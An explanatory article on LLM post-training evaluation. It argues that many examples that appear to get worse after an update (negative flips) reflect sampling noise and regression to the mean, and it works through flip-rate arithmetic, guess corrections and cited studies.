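# How much of the apparent backsliding after post-training is a statistical selection artifact

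## What it means for an example to get worse after training

Researchers who retrain a language model often compare it with the earlier version, example by example, and list the examples that the earlier version handled well and the new one handles badly. They call these examples forgotten, regressed or, in safety work, newly unsafe. Some of these losses are real, but others are a statistical selection artifact. A language model can give different answers to the same question, so the list includes examples on which the earlier version happened to do well or the new one happened to do badly. Part of the apparent loss therefore disappears when both versions answer again.

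### Post-training

A large language model is a neural network that generates text by predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Türkoğlu (2026), in *Large Language Models*, divides its training into two phases. Pre-training adjusts the network's numerical weights to reduce its errors in predicting the next token across a huge collection of text. Post-training is all the training that follows. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* divides it into three methods. Instruction tuning trains the model on requests paired with good answers. Preference alignment trains it to give the kind of answer that people rate higher. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards has it attempt problems that a program can check, such as mathematics problems, and makes the kinds of attempts that succeed more likely.

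Lambert shows the effect by giving two models the same unfinished sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. Llama 3.1 405B Base, which had only been pre-trained, gave George W. Bush's name and then continued with other politicians, executive orders and calendar trivia. Tülu 3 405B, a post-trained model, gave the name and the dates of Bush's two terms, then stopped. Both answers included the correct name but differed in form.

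Post-training can raise scores a great deal. Lambert reports that the Allen Institute for AI raised its small OLMoE Instruct model's average on popular benchmarks from 35 to 48 while changing little except the post-training. Post-training can also lower scores. Türkoğlu reports that preference training lowered the scores of OpenAI's InstructGPT models on some public language tests, a loss that researchers call an alignment tax. Mixing some of the original pre-training updates back in reduced the losses, but some remained, including on translation.

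### Why the same model gives different answers

To write an answer, the network assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The software draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the step with the longer text. Each draw affects the ones after it, so two answers to the same prompt can differ from the third word onward and reach different conclusions.

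A setting called temperature controls how random the choice of each token is. The software raises each token's probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results so that they sum to one. Suppose two candidate tokens have probabilities of 60% and 40% at temperature 1. At temperature 0.5 these become about 69% and 31%, and as the temperature approaches zero, the likelier token's probability approaches 100%. Always choosing the most probable token is called greedy decoding, and engineers usually request it by setting the temperature to zero.

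Answers still vary in practice under greedy decoding, although it removes the deliberate randomness and Türkoğlu, like many writers, treats it as deterministic. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces the variation to rounding in computer arithmetic. Rounding makes the sum depend on the order of additions: (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. A server processes requests in batches, the size of a batch depends on how busy the service is, and the batch size changes the order of the additions. If two tokens are nearly tied for first place, a tiny rounding difference can swap them, and the rest of the answer changes. With some commercial models, evaluators cannot request greedy decoding. According to OpenRouter (2026), a service that passes requests on to many companies' models, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 ignores any temperature users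 set.

A model often solves a problem on some attempts and not others, so its pass rate is more useful than a yes-or-no verdict on whether it can solve the problem. The pass rate is the probability that the model answers a given example acceptably (correctly or safely, depending on the test) on one attempt. It applies only to a particular prompt wording, temperature and grading rule. Because each answer is simply right or wrong, the pass rate can only be estimated, using the proportion of acceptable answers over many attempts. An example has got worse if its pass rate is lower after the update than before.

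### Four possible outcomes

If the old and new models each answer an example once, the example falls into one of four cells, depending on whether each answer is right or wrong. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2025) uses this scheme, with its own names for the cells, to study open models from the Qwen and Llama families.

| Before the update | After the update | Name used here | Name in Harmon and colleagues |
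|---|---|---|---|
| right | right | no flip | retention |
| right | wrong | negative flip | forgetting |
| wrong | right | positive flip | backward transfer |
| wrong | wrong | no flip | non-acquisition |

Backsliding is counted on individual examples because one fact does not substitute for another. If a model learns the name of one US president and forgets another, its average score stays the same even though it has lost a fact.

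Negative flips matter outside language models too. In *Regression-aware Continual Learning for Android Malware Detection*, Ghiani, Angioni and colleagues (2025) count them in programs that sort phone apps into harmful and harmless. The drop in accuracy after an update equals the rate of negative flips minus the rate of positive flips. They give the example of two hypothetical updates that change accuracy by the same amount, though one causes a single negative flip in ten samples and the other causes three. The second update must also have two more positive flips, which hide the extra damage in the average. In their experiments, up to 3–6% of the malware that a detector had caught slipped past it after an update. A customer who sees a known threat get through may well decide that the product has become worse, even if it now catches more malware overall.

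Negative flips are harder to interpret in language models than in malware detectors. A detector of the kind Ghiani and colleagues studied gives an app the same label every time it runs, so a negative flip after an update is a real change in how the detector treats that app. But a language model may solve a problem on one run and fail it on the next. A problem with a pass rate of 70% both before and after an update will still show up as a negative flip about one time in five. Harmon and colleagues give a more extreme example, in which two models that guess at random on yes-or-no questions show "forgetting" on a quarter of them, even though neither had any knowledge to forget.

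### Regression to the mean and the winner's curse

Regression to the mean is the tendency of cases selected for an extreme noisy measurement to look less extreme when measured again. The name goes back to Galton's 1886 paper *Regression towards Mediocrity in Hereditary Stature*, which compared about 930 adult children with their 205 sets of parents and found that the children deviated from average height by only two-thirds as much as their parents did. Galton credited the influence of more distant ancestors, but the effect is statistical and does not require a genetic cause. Senn (2011) points out in *Francis Galton and regression to the mean* that it also runs backwards, so tall children have parents who are, on average, shorter than they are.

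When someone selects the option with the highest measured value, that measurement tends to be too high, a bias called the winner's curse. According to Thaler and Imas (2025) in *Economics anomalies are interesting to read about, but do they matter?*, engineers at the oil company Atlantic Richfield coined the term. The company won drilling rights mainly at the sites where its geologists had been most optimistic, and then found less oil than it expected. Bazerman and Samuelson (1983), in *I Won the Auction but Don't Want the Prize*, reproduced the effect with 419 business students, who bid on collections of coins and paper clips worth $8 each. The students' estimates averaged $5.13, but the winning bids averaged $10.01.

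The winner's curse is the regression to the mean that follows from selecting the top results. Any noisy measurement combines a true value with an error. Selecting on the measurement favours cases whose errors helped them get selected, and those errors do not reliably recur when someone measures again. *Regression To The Mean Fallacies*, an online catalogue, lists the winner's curse as an example. How far the selected cases fall back depends on how much of the original measurement was noise. *Regressive research*, a critique of a method in the psychology of unconscious thought, describes the extreme case, a hypothetical awareness test that is as random as a coin toss. People the test labels "unaware" would perform just as well as everyone else, and an unwary experimenter would report a striking unconscious ability.

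A list of negative flips includes only examples where the old model's recorded answer was right and the new model's was wrong. Recorded accuracy on the list is therefore 100% before the update and 0% after it, whatever the pass rates are. If both models answer the examples again, the old model's accuracy tends to fall and the new model's tends to rise. An example with a 60% pass rate under both models can appear on the list, but its expected accuracy on fresh answers is 60% for both.

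In a medical example with much the same structure, Senn simulated blood pressure readings for 1,000 people on two occasions, with no treatment in between and no change in the population as a whole. On the first occasion, 285 of them had high readings. A doctor who calls back only those 285 will find that their average has dropped by more than 2 mmHg, and may credit whatever pill they took. People whose pressure was normal at first and high later would offset this drop, but they are among the 715 whom the doctor didn't call back. A list of negative flips leaves out the positive flips in the same way.

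(The word "regression" has an unrelated meaning in software engineering, where it refers to something that worked before an update and broke after it. Ghiani and colleagues use it in that sense.)

### Three claims that need different evidence

Discussions of forgetting often conflate the claims that average performance fell, that particular examples got worse, and that training erased knowledge. One of these claims can be true even when another that sounds stronger is false.

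A claim that average performance fell is about the mean pass rate over a whole test set. The natural evidence for it is the score on that set before and after the update. Because the examples were not selected by their outcomes, lucky and unlucky answers tend to cancel out. Negative flips alone cannot establish that the average fell, because the change depends equally on positive flips. If the mean pass rate really did fall, at least some examples got worse, but the average does not show which ones.

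An example gets worse after training if the new model's pass rate on it is lower than the old model's. This can happen to some examples even when the average pass rate holds steady or rises. One answer from each model is weak evidence of such a drop. A right answer from the old model shows only that its pass rate was above zero, and a wrong answer from the new model shows only that its pass rate is below 100%. Together, these results are consistent with a steep fall, no change, or even an improvement. If the pass rate on a problem rises from 50% to 60%, there is still a 20% chance that the old model answers correctly and the new model doesn't. Only repeated answers to the same example can distinguish these cases.

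Saying that a model has lost knowledge is a much stronger claim than saying its pass rate fell, because the rate can fall for other reasons. Harmon and colleagues manually examined errors from models given extra training on specialised material, including Qwen2.5-Coder. Asked a plain question about a US president, a coding model might respond and then continue into computer code, with the answer somewhere in the output, which made it hard to extract and grade. Adding a few worked examples to the prompt eased the problem. The model still had the fact but had become worse at presenting it in the expected form. Harmon and colleagues warn that even their measure of forgetting, which subtracts lucky guesses, may reflect a failure to elicit knowledge the model still has.

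Lambert defends the related view that post-training mostly draws out abilities already present in the pre-trained model, but thinks this probably holds only for lighter post-training, not the compute-heavy kind behind the leading models. Where it does hold, many apparent losses should be recoverable with a different prompt. Since the knowledge may not always survive, a convincing case for erasure has to include failed attempts to get the answer in other ways, such as rewording the question, adding worked examples or drawing many more samples.

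A list of flagged examples with one answer per model doesn't establish any of these claims by itself, but it does provide sensible candidates for retesting. It also shows that the updated model can fail on those examples. If the model helped with something dangerous, that may be reason enough to act, whether or not the update caused the failure.

### Why the size of the artifact matters

The question is how many flagged examples would still show a loss if both models answered again, and how large that loss would be. Most of the direct evidence comes from open models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters (learned weights), so any numerical answer applies most directly to those models.

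Release decisions depend on telling real regressions from noise. A team that treats every negative flip as a real regression may hold back a sound model, while one that routinely dismisses flips as noise may release a model with real damage in a narrow area that the average score hides.

Repairs are even easier to misjudge. Suppose developers train a model further on its flagged examples, test those examples again and find that half have recovered. Some would have recovered without the repair. Senn illustrates this with road junctions. If someone sacrifices a chicken at each of the junctions with the worst accident records, a before-and-after comparison will make the sacrifices appear to have reduced accidents. Developers can check how many examples recover without the repair by testing the unrepaired model on them again.

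The same difficulty affects the choice of training methods. Ghiani and colleagues tested a method that penalises a new malware detector for departing from the old one's output, most heavily on samples that the old one classified correctly. It cut negative flips by up to half, which is a real gain in consistency. With a language model, a lower flip count is harder to interpret, because anything that makes answers more repeatable can reduce it, including a lower temperature. Researchers who rank methods by flip counts could therefore mistake steadier answers for less forgetting.

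## How many losses an unchanged model would appear to show

An unchanged model will still produce negative flips if it takes the same test twice. All of these flips are false, so their number is the size of the artifact when there is no real loss. Simple arithmetic gives the expected number from the model's pass rates.

### Two runs of the same model

*Positive-Congruent Training* (2020), which introduced the terms negative flip and positive flip, defines the negative flip rate as the number of negative flips divided by the number of test examples. Suppose a model has pass rate p on a question and answers it twice, independently. The first answer is right with probability p and the second is wrong with probability 1 − p, so the question is a negative flip with probability p(1 − p). The expected negative flip rate for a test is the mean of p(1 − p) over its questions.

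A positive flip needs the same two results as a negative flip, in the opposite order, so it is equally likely. On average, an unchanged model therefore shows as many apparent gains as losses. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) derives the same flip probability from variances. A single right-or-wrong answer has variance p(1 − p), and the difference between two independent answers has twice that variance, 2p(1 − p), which equals the probability of a flip in either direction.

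The value of p(1 − p) is zero when a model always or never solves a question, 0.0475 at a pass rate of 95%, and 0.25, its maximum, at a pass rate of 50%. Noise alone therefore cannot raise the expected negative flip rate above 25%, which is the rate for the random guessers on yes-or-no questions that Harmon and colleagues described. A model's accuracy gives a tighter limit. If m is the mean pass rate, the mean of p(1 − p) equals m(1 − m) minus the variance of the pass rates across questions. For a model with 90% accuracy, the expected rate of negative flips from noise is therefore at most 9%, and it reaches 9% only if every question has a pass rate of 90%.

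### A test of 1,000 questions

Imagine a test on which a model nearly always solves 400 questions, nearly always fails 400, and solves the remaining 200 half the time.

| Pass rate | Questions | Expected negative flips |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 400 | 19 |
| 0.50 | 200 | 50 |
| 0.05 | 400 | 19 |
| All | 1,000 | 88 |

Two runs of this model will produce about 88 apparent losses and about 88 apparent gains. The number of losses varies by chance, with a standard deviation of about 9, so anything from 70 to 105 would be unremarkable. More than half of the losses come from the 200 questions in the middle.

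On the 88 flagged questions, recorded accuracy is 100% in the first run and 0% in the second. If the same model is run on those questions twice more, it should solve about 18 of the 19 easy ones, 25 of the 50 middling ones and 1 of the 19 hard ones each time. That makes 44 out of 88, or 50%, on both new runs, so the apparent fall of 100 points reflects no real change in accuracy.

### When some of the losses are real

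Suppose an update damages 30 of the 400 easy questions, cutting their pass rate from 0.95 to 0.05, and leaves the other 970 questions alone. Each damaged question has about a 90% chance of appearing as a negative flip (0.95 × 0.95), so about 27 appear on the list. The undamaged questions still add about 87 by chance. The list therefore has about 114 entries, 76% of which are false.

If both versions answer those 114 questions again, the old one should score about 60% and the new one about 39%. The real loss on these questions is about 21 points, compared with 100 points in the original record.

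The false share depends on both the noise and how much damage the update did. The next table repeats the calculation for different numbers of damaged questions.

| Questions that really fell from 0.95 to 0.05 | Negative flips | Of these, real | False share | Positive flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88 | 0 | 100% | 88 |
| 30 | 114 | 27 | 76% | 87 |
| 100 | 174 | 90 | 48% | 84 |
| 300 | 345 | 271 | 21% | 75 |

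Noise produces 74 to 88 false losses in every case, while the number of real losses grows from 0 to 271. The share of losses that are false should therefore be highest after light updates that do little damage, so no single percentage can describe post-training in general.

Some flagged questions are also more likely than others to have really got worse. In the case with 30 damaged questions, the old model nearly always solved about 45 of the flagged questions, and 61% of those really got worse. None of the 50 flagged questions from the middle group did. Questions in both groups have the same record of one right answer followed by one wrong one. *Regression To The Mean Fallacies* credits Truman Kelley, who wrote about educational measurement in the 1920s, as one of the first to see that identical scores can justify different conclusions when they come from groups with different typical scores.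 A researcher with only one answer per model can rarely tell which group a question belongs to.

The false share can also make a list look better than it is, because any fall in the pass rate counts as real, however small. Suppose the update only lowers the pass rate on the 200 middling questions from 0.50 to 0.40. Those questions now produce 60 negative flips instead of 50, on a list of 98. The false share is only 39%, because the pass rate on those 60 questions did fall. Yet on fresh answers, the two versions differ by about 6 points on the flagged questions, and most of the 60 flips would have happened without the update. A useful estimate of backsliding needs to include the size of the loss on fresh answers as well as the number of questions that have one.

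### Subtracting the positive flips

Noise produces equal numbers of flips in each direction on average, so subtracting the positive flips from the negative ones should cancel it. If a question's pass rate goes from p to q, the chance of a negative flip is p(1 − q) and the chance of a positive flip is q(1 − p). The difference is p − q, which is the fall in the pass rate. In the example with 30 damaged questions, 114 negative flips minus 87 positive flips is 27, which matches the true loss of 30 × 0.9 = 27 right answers, or 2.7 points of accuracy.

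This works on average, but a single comparison can be quite inaccurate. With one answer per question from each version, the difference between the two counts has a standard deviation of about 13 in this example. The sign test, a standard check that Wang describes, divides the difference by the square root of the total number of flips. Results beyond about 2 in either direction are unlikely to arise by chance. An update that ruined 30 questions would give 27/√201, or 1.9, just short of the usual threshold.

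A larger test would solve that problem, but at any test size the subtraction gives only the net change in accuracy, so it can't recover gross losses when there are also real gains. Suppose the update also raises 30 of the hard questions from 0.05 to 0.95. Both counts are now about 112 and the difference is zero, even though the model now almost always fails 30 questions it used to get right almost every time.

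Real updates do mix gains and losses in this way. In *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, Xu and Wu (2026) compared three commercial models, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, on 900 questions, with 50 answers per question from each model. They counted a question as changed only if the difference was statistically significant and at least 20 percentage points. From GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, the average score on IFBench, a test of following instructions, rose by 1.9 points. By that standard, 11.3% of the IFBench prompts improved and 8.3% got worse. All nine comparisons (three pairs of models on three tests) contained both kinds of change.

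Adding the two counts does not isolate the real losses either. Mitra and Mahmud (2026), in *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy*, call this sum churn and use it to study revised prompts for GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1 Mini, with no change to the models. On a 49-question test of hearsay law, 17 results changed for one model and 13 for the other, but each model's score moved by only one question. Churn counts changes that cancel out in the average, but noise inflates it by creating both apparent gains and apparent losses. Mitra and Mahmud acknowledge that output variability may account for part of the churn, though rerunning an unchanged prompt once on another test changed only 1 of 42 results.

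### Scores on a continuous scale

Many tests score each answer on a scale, such as a quality rating, so there are no flips to count. If researchers pick out the examples whose scores fell the most, those drops will also shrink on fresh answers.

The observed difference on an example is D = T + E, where T is the stable difference between the two models and E is noise. The best straight-line prediction of T from D has a slope equal to the variance of T divided by the variance of D, a ratio called the reliability of the difference. New noise averages zero, so the expected difference on fresh answers is T. If the models are equally good on average, the expected remaining difference is the observed difference times the reliability. If one is better on average, the observed difference shrinks towards that average gap instead of zero.

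The rule is exact when stable differences and noise both follow bell curves, but less accurate when changes are lopsided. In the example with 30 ruined questions, it predicts a remaining loss of 14 points on the flagged questions, while the exact figure is 21.

*The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (Fradkin, Si and Zervas, 2026) provides a measured reliability. Nine models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.1, answered 497 prompts five times each at temperature 0.7. The researchers scored each response by its estimated value to an average user, using a formula fitted to people's votes between pairs of responses. After they accounted for how good each model was overall and how well all the models did on each prompt, each model's remaining advantage or disadvantage on each prompt had a standard deviation of 0.54 on their scale. Repeated responses by the same model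 to the same prompt varied slightly more, with a standard deviation of 0.56.

The reliability of a single response as a measure of that prompt-specific advantage is 0.54²/(0.54² + 0.56²), or 0.48. If a model has an apparent advantage of 1 unit on a prompt based on one response, its expected advantage on a fresh response is about half a unit. Averaging five responses raises the reliability to 0.82, so most of the observed advantage would remain.

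The 0.48 doesn't apply directly to a model before and after training, because it describes estimated appeal to users rather than correctness and comes from comparing different models. Two versions of one model may well differ by much less, while each response stays just as noisy. Suppose an update changed the stable scores by amounts with a standard deviation of 0.2, and the noise in each response remained 0.56. The reliability of the difference would be 0.2²/(0.2² + 0.56² + 0.56²), or about 0.06, so an apparent fall of 1 unit would shrink to 0.06. For an unchanged model, the reliability of the difference would be zero, however reliably each response measured the model's quality, because there is no stable difference to find.

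Fradkin and colleagues also measured how much selection alone can achieve. For each prompt, they picked the one response out of ten that would suit the average user best. The chosen response beat an ordinary Gemini 2.5 Pro response by an average of 0.25 units when the ten came from ten different models, and by 0.32 when all ten came from Gemini 2.5 Pro. A user who receives the chosen response does benefit, but as a measure of the model's quality, the 0.32 gain would be entirely winner's curse. Measuring forgetting against the best of several checkpoints produces a similar inflation.

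### Repairs that appear to work

Regression to the mean also makes flagged examples seem to recover. The unchanged model failed all 88 flagged questions in its second run. If developers applied a repair that does nothing and tested those questions again, the model would pass about 44 of them, and the repair would appear to have fixed half of the failures.

A repair that makes the model worse can still appear to work. If it multiplied every pass rate by 0.8, accuracy on the whole test would fall from 50% to 40%. But the model would now pass about 35 of the 88 flagged questions, all of which it had been recorded as failing. A team that tested only those questions would report that it had repaired about two out of five.

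When some of the damage is real, only part of the apparent gain from a repair is an illusion. Of the 114 questions flagged after the update that damaged 30, the updated model would pass about 44 on a second attempt without any repair. A perfect repair, which restored all 30 damaged questions and changed nothing else, would raise that to about 68. The repair would therefore add about 24 passes, but anyone comparing the results with the original record would attribute all 68 to it. The original model would also fail about 46 of these questions on a fresh attempt, so the 46 failures left after the repair would not mean that it was incomplete.

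Retesting the unrepaired model on the list exposes this illusion, but only questions from outside the list would show whether the repair had done harm elsewhere. The drop in Senn's simulated blood pressure readings is the same illusion, and *Regression To The Mean Fallacies* raises the possibility that placebo effects in medicine are too.

### How pass rates determine the size of the artifact

Two tests with the same average score can have very different amounts of noise, depending on how the pass rates are spread across questions. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) works through a case in which pass rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The mean of p(1 − p), the chance that a model passes a question on one run and fails it on the next, is then 1/6, so an unchanged model would show negative flips on about 17% of questions. If every pass rate were 0 or 1, the model would show no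 negative flips, even with the same average score.

Wang proposes a more realistic U-shaped curve, in which many questions have pass rates near 0 or 1. The curve is a Beta distribution with parameters m and 1 − m, where m is the model's accuracy. The expected negative flip rate is then m(1 − m)/2, which is 12.5% for a model with 50% accuracy, 8% at 80% and 4.5% at 90%. The curve also implies that the flagged questions have an average pass rate of (1 + m)/3, so a model with 80% accuracy would score only 60% on fresh answers to them. Wang found that the curve fits measured pass rates well and predicts the noise in comparisons between many pairs of models. The exceptions include multiple-choice tests on which models score close to chance, where noise is higher because most pass rates are near the guessing rate.

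The formula badly overstates the artifact for some models. In *Beyond the Mean*, Cacioli (2026) gave four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters the same 2,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with ten options per question. Each model answered every question ten times at temperature 0.7. Cacioli reports the reliability of a single answer for each model, which is the share of the variation in right and wrong answers that comes from stable differences between questions. Multiplying m(1 − m) by one minus that reliability gives the expected negative flip rate between two runs.

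| Model | Accuracy | Reliability of one answer | Expected negative flips | Flips predicted by m(1 − m)/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 37.0% | 0.780 | 5.1% | 11.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 38.6% | 0.735 | 6.3% | 11.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 44.9% | 0.894 | 2.6% | 12.4% |
| Qwen3 8B | 47.7% | 0.958 | 1.0% | 12.5% |

On 2,000 questions, that is about 126 false losses for Llama 3.1 and only 21 for Qwen3, although the two models have roughly similar accuracy and are almost the same size. They differ in how often their answers change between attempts. Even Llama 3 got 906 questions wrong on all ten attempts and 524 right on all ten, so most of the flips come from fewer than a third of the questions. Where answers are this consistent, most negative flips after a substantial update could well be real.

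Choosing questions near the edge of a model's ability makes more results change by chance. In *Phantom Gains*, Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested an unchanged Qwen3-8B twice with greedy decoding. On 200 problems from the mathematics test MATH-500, it appeared to lose 9 and gain 6, so 7.5% of the results changed. A split that uneven is common when losses and gains are equally likely. On 1,163 problems chosen to include many that the model solves only some of the time, 18.9% changed. Researchers often favour such problems because training can make a visible difference on them, but their results also change most easily by chance.

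### What a low temperature changes

A lower temperature usually reduces the number of flips, but Miller advises against using it to remove noise. In one of his examples, a model answers true-or-false questions with a single token, and its pass rates at temperature 1 are spread evenly between 0% and 100%. At temperature 0, every pass rate above 50% becomes 100% and every one below becomes 0%. This removes the randomness within each question but triples the variance between questions.

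Under greedy decoding, a tiny change in the model can flip an answer. If an update moves the probability of the right token from 51% to 49%, the answer changes from right to wrong every time. Comparing two runs of the old model wouldn't reveal this risk, since neither would flip. The loss is real for anyone who uses greedy decoding, but it is a poor measure of how much the model has forgotten. Wang found a similar trade-off on CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code. At temperature 0.8, most of the noise came from variation among answers to the same question, while at 0.2 most came from differences between questions. The total noise was about the same.

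Even at temperature zero, some systems vary much more between runs than others. Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks*, found that only 0.7%, 2.0% and 2.7% of results ever changed across repeated runs on three services. *WatchPoint* (2026), a study of AI systems that build websites, compared first attempts by the same coding model under identical conditions and found that 113 of 980 tasks (11.5%) switched between pass and fail. For another model, 12.7% of 820 tasks switched. These coding tasks require long outputs, so a small early difference probably has more chances to grow. All these figures count flips in both directions, so the expected share of apparent losses is about half as large.

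Server conditions account for some of the variation. When Xu and colleagues sent the same 200 problems to Qwen3-8B with 64 requests running at once, 8% of the greedy results changed between two passes, compared with 2% when they sent one request at a time. *Most of the LLM Routing Gap Is Task Type* (2026) reports an overall flip rate of 5.37% between two runs of 14 models, but individual models ranged from zero to 10.88%. An unchanged-model baseline therefore applies only to a particular model, test and way of running the test.

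### Dependence between answers

The p(1 − p) formula assumes that the two answers to a question are independent. If they tend to agree, for instance because both runs use the same random seed, there will be fewer flips. With a correlation of c between the two results, the probability of a negative flip is p(1 − p)(1 − c). A cached copy of the first answer has a correlation of 1 with it, so it never flips. Using cached copies would make the baseline look like zero, but fresh answers from an updated model would still vary by chance as much as before.

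The expected count is right even if results on different questions are dependent, but dependence makes the actual count less predictable. In *WatchPoint*, tasks belong to larger projects, and in one project seven tasks flipped between the two runs while its score dropped from 30% to zero. Problems with a service can have a similar effect. *Most of the LLM Routing Gap Is Task Type* warns that two runs are not enough to distinguish a temporary fault during one of them from a less consistent model.

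The pass rate must also stay the same between runs, which requires the same prompt and grading. Chen and colleagues found that rewording prompts without changing their meaning caused much more variation than repeating them, with typical standard deviations 11 to 58 times as large. If developers change the prompt format when they update a model, that alone may flip some questions, and running the old model twice with the old format would not show how many.

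## Flip counts from one answer per model

Several studies have counted the questions that language models answered correctly before an update and incorrectly after it. The counts range from about 1% of a test's questions to more than 25%. Each count includes both real losses and noise, but the number of positive flips (wrong before, right after), the accuracy of the two models and the way the researchers sampled the answers give a rough idea of how much is noise.

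### Losses after different kinds of training

Harmon and colleagues compared nearly 30 pairs of open models with 3 to 32 billion parameters, each pair being a model before and after further training. They used 12 public benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice and split into nearly 100 subjects, and six sets of mathematics problems that require a written answer. They ran every test at least three times at temperature 0.6 and averaged the flip rates.

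Averaging over runs makes a flip rate more precise but does not remove the flips caused by noise. Each run still pairs one old answer with one new answer, so a question with an unchanged pass rate of 50% counts as forgotten in about a quarter of the runs. The overall rates typically varied between runs by half a point or less, but a rate that repeatable can still consist largely of noise.

The table gives the lowest and highest overall rates for each kind of training, after a correction for lucky guesses.

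| Kind of training | Models | Negative flips | Positive flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| More pre-training on code or mathematics | Qwen2.5 Coder and Math, 3B to 32B | 6.4–12.9% | 4.2–6.3% |
| Instruction tuning | Qwen2.5, Qwen2.5 Coder and Llama 3.1, 3B to 32B | 6.7–13.0% | 7.4–11.4% |
| Reasoning training from a base or mathematics model | QwQ, DeepSeek-R1 distillations and Qwen2.5 Math Instruct, 7B to 32B | 5.4–21.4% | 6.7–15.4% |
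| Reasoning training from an instruction-tuned model, little data | s1.1 and LIMO, 7B to 32B | 2.6–7.7% | 5.8–9.1% |
| Reasoning training from an instruction-tuned model, much data | OpenThinker, INTELLECT-2, OpenMath2 and Nemotron code models, 7B to 32B | 1.3–28.8% | 1.4–9.7% |

These rates leave out the written mathematics problems, where the gains were often much larger. QwQ-32B, for example, went from wrong to right on 54.8% of those problems and from right to wrong on 1.1%. Harmon and colleagues call losses below 10% low and those of 10–20% moderate, and conclude that forgetting is milder in widely used models than earlier research on sequential training suggested. They found no systematic difference between reinforcement learning and training on worked solutions. Models trained on a narrow range of material tended to lose more than models trained on a mixture.

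The largest losses exceed the corresponding gains by too much to be noise, which adds about equally to both counts. OpenMath2, an 8-billion-parameter model trained on mathematics, lost 28.8% of the questions and gained 4.2%, a gap of nearly 25 points. The correction for guessing subtracts the same amount from both counts, so it doesn't change the gap.

Even a real fall in the score may come from the form of the answers. Some coding models, for example, embedded facts in code, and some answered with a number when the options had letters. Harmon and colleagues used another model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, to extract the answers more reliably. This moderated the most extreme results but left the overall pattern in place.

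The counts are much less informative when losses and gains are similar. Instruction tuning of the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model produced losses of 8.0% and gains of 8.9%. The model may have lost many abilities and gained many others, many of its answers may have changed by chance, or both.

In comparisons that start from a base model, the prompt also changes. Base models saw worked examples before each question, while instruction-tuned models saw only instructions and the question, so some flips may come from the prompt. When Harmon and colleagues tested the specialised base models without worked examples, the apparent forgetting grew substantially, and they judged the increase to be spurious. Comparisons between two instruction-tuned models avoid this problem. Their Culture category has some of the largest losses, including 25.3% for the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B against gains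 of 3.9%, but it consists of just two tasks, on sports and film recommendations.

Harmon and colleagues also find more forgetting when they count flips than when they subtract one average score from another, and they call the extra forgetting genuine. Some of it may be, but the same pattern would appear if an unchanged model answered each question twice, so the larger number is not evidence that the losses are real.

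### A correction for lucky guesses

Harmon and colleagues recognised that guessing creates false flips on multiple-choice tests, and they subtract an estimate of their number. They assume that a model either knows the answer to a question or picks one of the k options at random. A model with accuracy a then gets a share (1 − a)/(k − 1) of the questions right by luck. With four options and 70% accuracy, the model is wrong on 30% of questions and right by luck on another 10%, so it guesses on 40% and knows the other 60%.

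To estimate the false losses, they multiply the share of lucky guesses before the update by the share of wrong answers after it:

false losses = (1 − a_before)/(k − 1) × (1 − a_after)

They subtract the result from the observed negative flip rate, and replace any negative answer with zero.

The formula subtracts too little when the model guesses on the same questions before and after the update. Suppose the model with 70% accuracy doesn't change. It guesses on 40% of the questions, and each guess has a 1/4 chance of being right the first time and a 3/4 chance of being wrong the second time. Luck therefore produces negative flips on 0.40 × 1/4 × 3/4 = 7.5% of the test. The formula subtracts only 0.10 × 0.30 = 3.0 points, so an unchanged model appears to have forgotten 4.5% of the questions.

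The formula wrongly treats the questions the model guessed correctly before the update as a random sample of the test. It multiplies their share of the test, 10%, by the error rate on all questions, 30%. But the model is still guessing on those questions after the update, so its error rate on them is 75%. Under the same assumptions, an unchanged model has a false loss rate of (1 − a)/k, and the formula is exact only when the model guesses on every question.

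| Accuracy of an unchanged model, four options | Negative flips from luck | Formula removes | Reported as forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 18.8% | 18.8 points | 0% |
| 50% | 12.5% | 8.3 points | 4.2% |
| 70% | 7.5% | 3.0 points | 4.5% |
| 90% | 2.5% | 0.3 points | 2.2% |

With four options, the remaining error is at most 4.7 points, so it could make up much of a 5% loss but cannot explain a loss of 15% or 20%.

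Harmon and colleagues illustrate the correction with a model whose accuracy drops from 80% to 70% on a four-option test, with raw forgetting of 10%. They put the corrected figure at about 6%, but their formula subtracts 0.20/3 × 0.30, or 2 points, which leaves 8%. The formula and example are the same in their October 2025 preprint and in the version published at the ICLR conference in 2026.

The correction can also remove too much, because it assumes that a model either knows the answer or guesses. A model that gives the same wrong answer every time does neither, and it produces no false flips on that question. The formula uses only accuracy, so it still treats the error as a sign of guessing. In Cacioli's data, where models answered ten-option questions repeatedly, the expected rate of negative flips between two runs of the unchanged Llama 3.1 8B was 6.3%, and the formula would subtract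 too little, 4.2 points. For Qwen3 8B, the expected rate was 1.0%, and the formula would subtract too much, 3.0 points.

Harmon and colleagues used the repeated runs to try a stricter measure. They took the runs two at a time and kept only the questions that each model got right both times or wrong both times. They then calculated what share of these questions had gone from right to wrong. If both models guess among four options, a question has a 3.5% chance of counting as a loss under this measure, compared with 18.8% when each model answers once. For the unchanged model with 70% accuracy, the stricter measure would show a loss of about 1.9%, less than half of what the formula leaves.

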